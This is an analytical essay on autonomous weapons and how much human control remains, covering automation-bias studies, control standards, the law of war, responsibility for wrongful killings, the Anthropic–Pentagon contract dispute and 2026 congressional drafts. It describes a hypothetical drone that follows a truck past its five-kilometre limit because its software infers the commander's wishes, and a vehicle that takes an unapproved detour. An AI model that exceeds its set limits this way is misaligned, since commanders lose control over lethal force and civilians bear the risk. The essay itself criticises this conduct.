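Supporters of autonomous weapons say that critics compare machines with an imaginary, perfect soldier. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a mistake made by real soldiers. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, and was 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts showed the enemy closing in, snipers reported movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire, but they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers.

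Ramos nevertheless opposes letting machines make such decisions in close combat. He thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions between them might have prevented the error, but that only people can judge intent. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work where there is little clutter, such as at high altitude or on the open ocean.

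This distinction is sensible, but open sky is not always simple. Both Patriot shootdowns happened there, among thousands of friendly flights. It is also hard to show that more data and computing power can never close the gap in judgment. A commander choosing a weapon now needs to know which one makes fewer and less serious mistakes in that setting, whether or not the software understands anything.

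Another argument for autonomous weapons is that they need not fire in self-defense. A frightened soldier may shoot someone who turns out to be unarmed, while an uncrewed vehicle can wait and risk being destroyed. Fear of attack does cause errors. Central Command concluded that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. But remotely piloted vehicles offer the same advantage, which also depends on an army being willing to lose the machine. US policy already exempts from senior review some autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. If the machine is guarding an airfield full of people, waiting puts them at risk.

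The most convincing reply is that commanders can limit where the drones operate, for how long, and which types of target they attack. In the base-rate illustration, suppose planners confine the drones to a corridor with 1,000 objects, 80 of them valid targets. The same software would flag 76 valid targets and about 18 other objects, so roughly four in five flags would be correct. Wrong flags would fall from 198 to about 18, while the drones would miss only 19 of the 95 valid targets they would otherwise have flagged. A time limit also reduces wrong flags, because fewer other objects can enter the corridor.

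Limiting a weapon to certain types of target works only if its software can tell the types apart, as the Patriot cases show. Planners also need to know where valid targets are likely to be, although they would have less need for a weapon that searches if they knew the exact locations.

Kramer reports that some experts argue AI should be required in future weapons, because ordinary shells and unguided bombs cannot detect what they are about to hit. This is a good argument for software that can call off an attack. If a person chooses the target and the software can only veto it, a wrong attack requires both to be wrong. With independent error rates of 2 percent each, that would happen in 0.04 percent of cases. In practice the two would sometimes make the same mistake, since both may rely on the same blurred picture, but adding a veto should not increase wrong attacks unless it makes people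 less careful. Software that is allowed to choose a new target when the original one is missing lacks this safeguard, because it can attack something that no person selected.

All these replies depend on comparisons that militaries have hardly begun to publish. A fair trial would give the same scenes to people alone, software alone and people using software, with the same information and time. It would include civilians, friendly troops and decoys in realistic proportions, and a team that tried to fool each group. Testers would count missed targets as well as wrong attacks, because a weapon that never fires makes no wrong attacks. They would also report wrong attacks per 1,000 objects seen, so readers could work out the results for a place with a different base rate.

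Combat records could show whether the trial results hold up, but only if they include reliable counts of both attacks and victims. Such counts are still a long way off, as the Maven program shows. The software reached American forces in Somalia in December 2017, and Shabibi found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm there. According to his article's headline, harm increased. But the number of strikes the software supported is secret, and comparing dates alone cannot separate its effect from changes in the number or kind of strikes. To isolate that effect, investigators would need to know which strikes used the software, what it flagged and who was killed, including in cases like Barisha where the military and the survivors disagree.

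## What human control remains

Governments, campaigners and military researchers have proposed several standards for judging whether people who approve an attack before launch still control the weapon. The same weapon can meet one standard and fail another.

### Judgment, control and command

The directive sets the US standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that a person must assess the place where the weapon will operate and decide to deploy it, after which the weapon can work by itself. The judgment covers how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The directive sets no minimum level of human judgment.

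Article 36 began promoting the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and many states and campaigners took it up, but it has no agreed definition. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier reviews to list what most versions have in common. Operators need training, clear information about the weapon and its surroundings, and a way to intervene, with enough time to understand what they are looking at. Engineers must have tested the weapon until its behavior is predictable and reliable, and someone must be accountable for it from design to retirement.

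Hepworth and colleagues think this standard is too strict. Letting a person step in at any moment requires a constant link, which an enemy can jam, and limits the machine to human speed. They propose "meaningful human command" instead, modeled on mission command, in which an officer tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves them to work out how. The term comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who used it more narrowly to mean a set of permitted actions written in advance, like the instructions patients leave about their medical care. Hepworth and colleagues' version lets the machine interpret the commander's intent.

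In one example of a rescue, a commander puts an unconscious soldier on a driverless vehicle, chooses one of three routes and instructs the vehicle to report any detour that adds more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way around adds 7 percent. The vehicle sends a request for permission, which doesn't get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through and approves.

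That is surely right for an ambulance, but a weapon that did the same would break the limit that made it acceptable to launch. Suppose a drone ordered to stay within five kilometers followed a truck to seven because its software inferred how badly the commander wanted the truck. Directive 3000.09 instead requires a weapon that cannot finish within the intended time and area to stop or seek operator input.

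The analogy also has a problem, and Hepworth and colleagues supply most of the evidence for it. Their table lists the principles of mission command with an earlier researcher's ratings of how well each applies to machines. Accepting risk applies, mutual trust does not, and shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and disciplined initiative are rated "Yes and No". Officers can safely give each other loose orders because of the principles that apply to machines only partly or not at all.

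### Five seconds, one corridor, fifty drones

An operator supervising an autonomous weapon might have five seconds to veto a shot. US policy would very likely allow this, since the directive has a category for supervised weapons and the officer who switched the weapon on has already exercised judgment. Under meaningful human control, whether this is acceptable depends on what the operator can learn in five seconds. Noticing the alarm, reading the track and pressing a button might take four seconds, which leaves time to stop an obvious mistake but not to radio another ship. There may be nothing more to learn about a missile closing over open sea, but in a town there nearly always is. Meaningful human command could be satisfied without a veto, because commanders exercise control through their orders.

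Suppose a commander gives a group of drones a corridor four kilometers long and a limit of 30 minutes, then loses contact with them. This is close to Sayler's description of the American standard, and it is what Hepworth and colleagues mean by command. They define meaningful human control as direct oversight with a capacity to intervene, so this arrangement no longer qualifies once contact is lost. Many supporters of the phrase are less strict and accept limits on area and duration as a form of control, because a commander can foresee fairly well what will happen in a small place during a short time. They might therefore accept half an hour over empty sea, but not two days over a city. Their reading seems better, because under the strict one, the homing torpedoes that navies have fired since 1943 would not count as under meaningful human control.

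One person supervising 50 drones has 12 seconds for each of them in every ten minutes. By the fan-out equation, that works only if no drone needs more. It may be enough time to check that every drone is inside its boundaries, but not to examine five possible targets properly if they are reported in the same minute. The American standard contains no ratio of weapons to supervisors. Under meaningful human control, this arrangement could be acceptable for flying, but for approving attacks only if attacks were rare. Meaningful human command treats the 50 drones as a subordinate unit, much like a company of soldiers under a captain. Unlike the drones, however, a captain's lieutenants and sergeants understand their orders, notice when circumstances have made them out of date, and can refuse them.

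### Automation bias

All of this depends on a person with a veto using it when the machine is wrong, and people often don't. Laboratory studies have found evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, for decades.

In a classic experiment, reported in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flying task that included watching a set of gauges. Some students had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed attention. The researchers told them that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce a problem, the students who had it responded correctly only 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid on the same problems. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students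 followed it about 65 percent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, tested a decision closer to the one at issue. Participants saw a quick series of aerial pictures of people, each marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, they changed it in roughly three-fifths of cases in the first experiment and two-thirds in the second, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50.

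More than 500 people took part in those two experiments, but they were not soldiers and no lives were at stake. They were also unsure of their first answers, so it was reasonable to consider a second opinion, but they gave too much weight to an adviser they had reason to doubt. A military crew that knows how its system behaves might do better, although the Patriot crews of 2003 had that knowledge and the Army had trained them to trust the system.

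A two-day training course could conceivably make operators more likely to defer too much to AI than no training would. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the revision of the directive, and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to defer too much, and the tendency leveled off among the most knowledgeable.

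Accountability seems to be a more dependable remedy. In a follow-up to the flying experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would be held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Those students made fewer errors of both kinds. So it matters in practice, as well as morally, whether a weapon's operator expects to have to justify using it.

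### Speed and staff savings draw on the same attention

The two promises that drive autonomy, faster operations and lower personnel costs, both reduce the time people have to review each strike. Suppose six officers check 60 recommended strikes an hour, so each strike gets six minutes of one officer's attention. If better software triples the number of recommendations and the headquarters halves its staff, three officers must check 180 an hour, and each strike gets one minute. Human control can weaken in this way without anyone deciding to weaken it.

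The usual solution is to let software handle the cases it classifies with high confidence and send only the rest to an officer. But a recognition network can assign high confidence to a wrong classification. If it classified a bus as a launcher with 99 percent confidence, the case would never reach the officer's screen.

Pentagon leaders have openly favored speed. Basumallik and colleagues report that Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 2026 contains the phrase "speed wins" and says that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment".

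On 16 September 2026, witnesses in Washington told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, that human approval might not amount to human control. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that much of the concern was about software that recommends targets, which leaves a person formally responsible for a choice the software has shaped. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said that in many cases the person who makes the final decision lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation. She also doubted that someone supervising several AI-enabled systems could spot a bad recommendation and act before it did harm, and cited Ukraine, where AI has cut the time for some decisions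 from hours to minutes.

This was testimony rather than a measurement, and minutes can be enough if the question is simple, but the testimony fits the experiments well. A useful test of any approval step would be to insert known errors into the recommendations and count how many the officers reject, and a complete absence of rejections would be cause for concern.

### The Minab school

The hearing also discussed a missile strike that hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026, at the start of the American campaign against Iran. Iranian officials said it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary US military inquiry had found American forces responsible. Officers had set the target using outdated intelligence that still showed the school building as part of a neighboring naval base.

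We also know that US forces used AI-assisted targeting software in the campaign, because Pentagon leaders have praised Maven's contribution to it. Critics allege that software put the school on the target list, or that the pace it made possible left nobody time to notice how old the data were. The public record appears to contain neither proof of these claims nor a targeting log that would disprove them. There is also no sign that the weapon selected the school autonomously, so any role AI played at Minab came before launch.

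Old data can mislead planners with or without software. Software would have passed on the old entry as readily as a correct one, and faster planning passes on more entries of both kinds. A person who compared this entry with a recent satellite picture might well have seen a school. Investigators should therefore ask whose job it was to make that comparison and how many minutes they had for it, since they would learn more about human control from this than from the name of the officer who approved the strike.

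### What the law of war asks

Two rules matter most here. Under the rule of distinction, attackers must tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and may aim only at combatants and military objects. They also may not attack people who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Under the rule of proportionality, even an attack on a lawful target is illegal if the attacker expects harm to civilians that would be "excessive" compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage. Attackers must also take precautions, which include calling off an attack when it becomes clear that it would break either rule.

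Distinction seems to be partly a recognition problem. Software may be able to tell a tank from a tractor, but a man with a rifle may be a soldier, a shepherd or a policeman, and a soldier may be trying to surrender without a white flag. Much depends on how the person behaves and what happened shortly before.

Proportionality is harder to automate because it requires comparing two unlike things, civilian harm and military advantage, and the military advantage of a strike keeps changing. A rocket launcher about to fire on a city may justify a serious risk to the family next door, but the same launcher with a broken axle probably doesn't, even though it matches the same target profile.

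A commander can leave less of this weighing to software by doing some of it in advance, assuming the worst case. If the drones may not attack any launcher within 300 meters of a building, the software doesn't have to weigh a family's safety against the value of the target. But the rule will also let many launchers escape that a person on the spot could lawfully have hit. Military planners who want drones that adapt to whatever they encounter are asking for fewer of these crude limits, which leaves more of the weighing to software.

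Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has argued since the 2000s that machines could eventually obey these rules better than people do. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin wrote that a robot doesn't need to fire in self-defense and doesn't feel panic or a desire for revenge. It can combine information from more sensors than a soldier can, and it doesn't discard evidence that contradicts expectations, as frightened people often do. A robot might also record and report what the soldiers it works with did.

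Arkin's evidence about those comrades comes from a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by an Army mental health team. Fewer than half of the soldiers and Marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians, for instance by hitting them or destroying their property unnecessarily. Only 55 percent of soldiers and 40 percent of Marines said they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian.

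Arkin also proposed a mechanism called the "ethical governor", which sits between the software that plans an attack and the hardware that fires. It checks each proposed shot against written constraints from the law of war and the rules of engagement, estimates harm to civilians, and blocks any shot that breaks a constraint. A person can override the block but must explicitly accept responsibility.

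The governor depends on accurate inputs. If the recognition software has labeled a school bus as a troop carrier, the shot may satisfy every constraint, and the governor will then allow it. Someone also has to give the governor a number for military advantage. Arkin accepted that no existing system was good enough, and preferred a moratorium to a ban so that research could continue. The argument is hard to refute as a claim about what might be possible, because soldiers set a low standard in that survey. It has little bearing on weapons now in the field, which have a trained recognizer and a trigger but, as far as anyone has shown, nothing like a governor.

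### Who answers for a wrongful killing

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that using autonomous weapons would be wrong because nobody could fairly be blamed for what they did. His example was an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly signaled that they are surrendering, which would be a war crime if a pilot did it.

Sparrow argues that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, because killing people without anyone answering for it treats them as vermin. He considers the programmers, the commander and the machine. The programmers are hard to hold responsible if they warned the buyer that the system would sometimes attack the wrong target, and a system that learns will in any case act in ways they neither intended nor predicted. The commander ordered the mission, but the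 more autonomous the machine is, the less that order determines what it attacks, and it seems unfair to punish an officer for a choice the machine made. The machine cannot suffer, so it cannot be punished in any sense that would satisfy the victims' families. If these are the only candidates, nobody is responsible for the deaths, and the weapon cannot be used justly.

Critics have mostly disputed the step about the commander. Hepworth and colleagues write that a chain of human decisions always leads to the point of deployment, so there is always a chain of responsibility. An officer who releases a weapon knowing that it may attack the wrong people has taken that risk on their behalf, even if the precise error is a surprise. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about civil liability for AI systems in general, including autonomous weapons. Common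 law requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it comes about. An AI system's unpredictability is therefore part of the risk its user accepted and does not excuse them.

That answers Sparrow on whether the commander has done something blameworthy, but it is weaker support for the claim that anyone would be convicted. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, or in some courts recklessness, and an officer who used an approved weapon according to its manual may have had none of these. Commanders can also be liable for crimes by subordinates that they should have prevented, but a machine doesn't commit crimes. American law bars most negligence suits over combat. The state may owe compensation, which would help the survivors, but no individual would have answered for the deaths.

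The size of the responsibility gap depends on the weapon. Sparrow imagined machines with something like reasons of their own and compared them to child soldiers. Existing weapons are closer to mines. Someone who writes a target profile that fits the propane tanks at a gas station, and sends a drone there, is responsible for the result in the ordinary sense. Responsibility is harder to assign when many people each did a small part, such as writing the recognizer, setting the threshold, drawing the corridor or watching 50 screens. Armies already faced that problem when a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado.

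### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, were in a contract dispute over who may set limits on these weapons. Anthropic had been supplying its models to the Pentagon under terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. It gave Anthropic an ultimatum and raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry in the name of national defense. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) explains the law and the ultimatum.

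Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons because current AI was too unreliable, but it did not rule them out permanently. In a public statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine were vital and that fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to national defense. He wrote that current AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and, without proper oversight, could not match the judgment of professional troops. Amodei said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve the systems' reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

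Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote the same day that the department had no interest in the uses of AI that Anthropic was refusing to allow: mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". But he wrote that the military would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". When Anthropic did not give way, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

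Amodei meant weapons that take people out of the loop entirely and automate both target selection and the attack. A commander who sets an area and a time limit is literally "involved", so a weapon could satisfy Parnell's description and still be one Anthropic would not support.

The Pentagon has a serious point about authority, because elected governments, unlike companies, answer for how they fight, and no commander wants to learn in the middle of an operation how a supplier's lawyers read a clause. Anthropic also has a serious point, because the maker of a system may know better than its buyer where it fails, no American law forbids autonomous weapons, and a company is normally free to decline a sale. But a supplier's refusal is weak protection for civilians, since the buyer can go elsewhere. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. Its chief executive,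 Sam Altman, said the agreement included "human responsibility for the use of force", which requires someone to answer for an attack but doesn't require anyone to approve it.

Claude would not have been steering drones into trucks either. A large language model would more plausibly be used in orchestration software, which the directive covers least clearly.

### What Congress has proposed

A statute would settle the argument about authority, and Congress spent much of 2026 drafting one. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the annual defense bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the provisions on autonomous weapons mostly follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted them into the base text. The committee endorsed autonomous weapons rather than banning them, and urged the Pentagon to "maximize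 uses" of the technology.

The draft would write the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" and its review process into law and specify in more detail what they require. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, receive adequate monitoring data, and have some way to intervene or end its mission. A fail-safe would have to allow manual control. The draft would also bar AI from any part in a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it would not bar AI from choosing nuclear targets. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

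A strict interpretation of the supervision rule would exclude any drone that searches for targets after jamming has cut its link, which is the use with the strongest military case. A looser interpretation would allow such a drone if a timer shut it down after half an hour, because the timer would count as a way to end its mission. The Pentagon would be the first to decide which interpretation applies.

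The draft also requires that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, describe a provision by Senator Mark Kelly as meant to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force. But an officer can be responsible for a strike without exercising authority over it, for example if it happened while they were asleep. Senator Adam Schiff proposed separate design and safety requirements in his own bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

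The House draft was less extensive. Basumallik and colleagues report that it gave the Pentagon a year to update its policy and required procedures to identify which people authorize, supervise and stop each use of force. The second requirement is modest, but it directly addresses the problem of many hands. Neither draft would necessarily end the directive's waivers for urgent military needs, and the Senate draft does not mention them. But last year's defense act requires the Pentagon, within 30 days of granting a waiver, to tell Congress why it did so and how long the waiver should last. Basumallik and colleagues would also require it to report extensions, so that a temporary waiver could not run for years without Congress knowing.

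The compromise text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. Its procurement and research titles include sections on autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships, standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones, and the test office's annual reports. No section heading in those two titles mentions human judgment. This is only weak evidence that negotiators dropped the Senate's framework, because last year Congress put the waiver rule in Title X and the main AI provisions in Title XV. If the framework survived, it is most likely in the corresponding parts of the new bill.

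### Limits on targets, and promises between governments

The Senate's approach mainly concerns design and procedure, while the approach the ICRC published in 2021 concerns what autonomous weapons may attack and where. The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict or explain. All others could attack only objects that are military by nature, for a limited time, in a limited area and on a limited scale, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. A person would have to be able to supervise them and shut them down in time.

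These rules are easier to apply than any of the standards of control. The ten quadcopters sent toward Bakhmut with orders to destroy everything would be illegal because they targeted people, whatever their commander's intent. A drone that hunts tanks in open country could be legal, even though tanks have crews. But the rules would restrict armies considerably, because few battlefields in Ukraine are free of civilian objects and supervision requires a communications link that can be broken. States that rely on these weapons have little reason to accept all of the rules.

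Diplomats in Geneva have moved away from the phrase "meaningful human control". Hepworth and colleagues note that the group working under the UN convention on certain conventional weapons now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control", and makes what is required depend on context. The text that 128 countries agreed on in September 2026 is an achievement after more than a decade of talks, if only because they now share a definition, but it is not binding. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a treaty. In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC called for binding rules by the end of 2026, but none appeared to be in place by early December.

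The US and China, the two governments that matter most for AI, have only made statements about human control of it. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said that AI should stay "always under human control". Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reported a more specific claim by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that claim. Two years earlier, Xi and President Joe Biden had stated in writing that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

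China has favored a definition of autonomous weapons so narrow that hardly anything meets it, and American policy counts the decision to activate a weapon as human judgment. Both governments could therefore keep Bessent's promise without changing any of their weapons. Neither has said whether the commander with the corridor and the 30-minute limit would count as involved.
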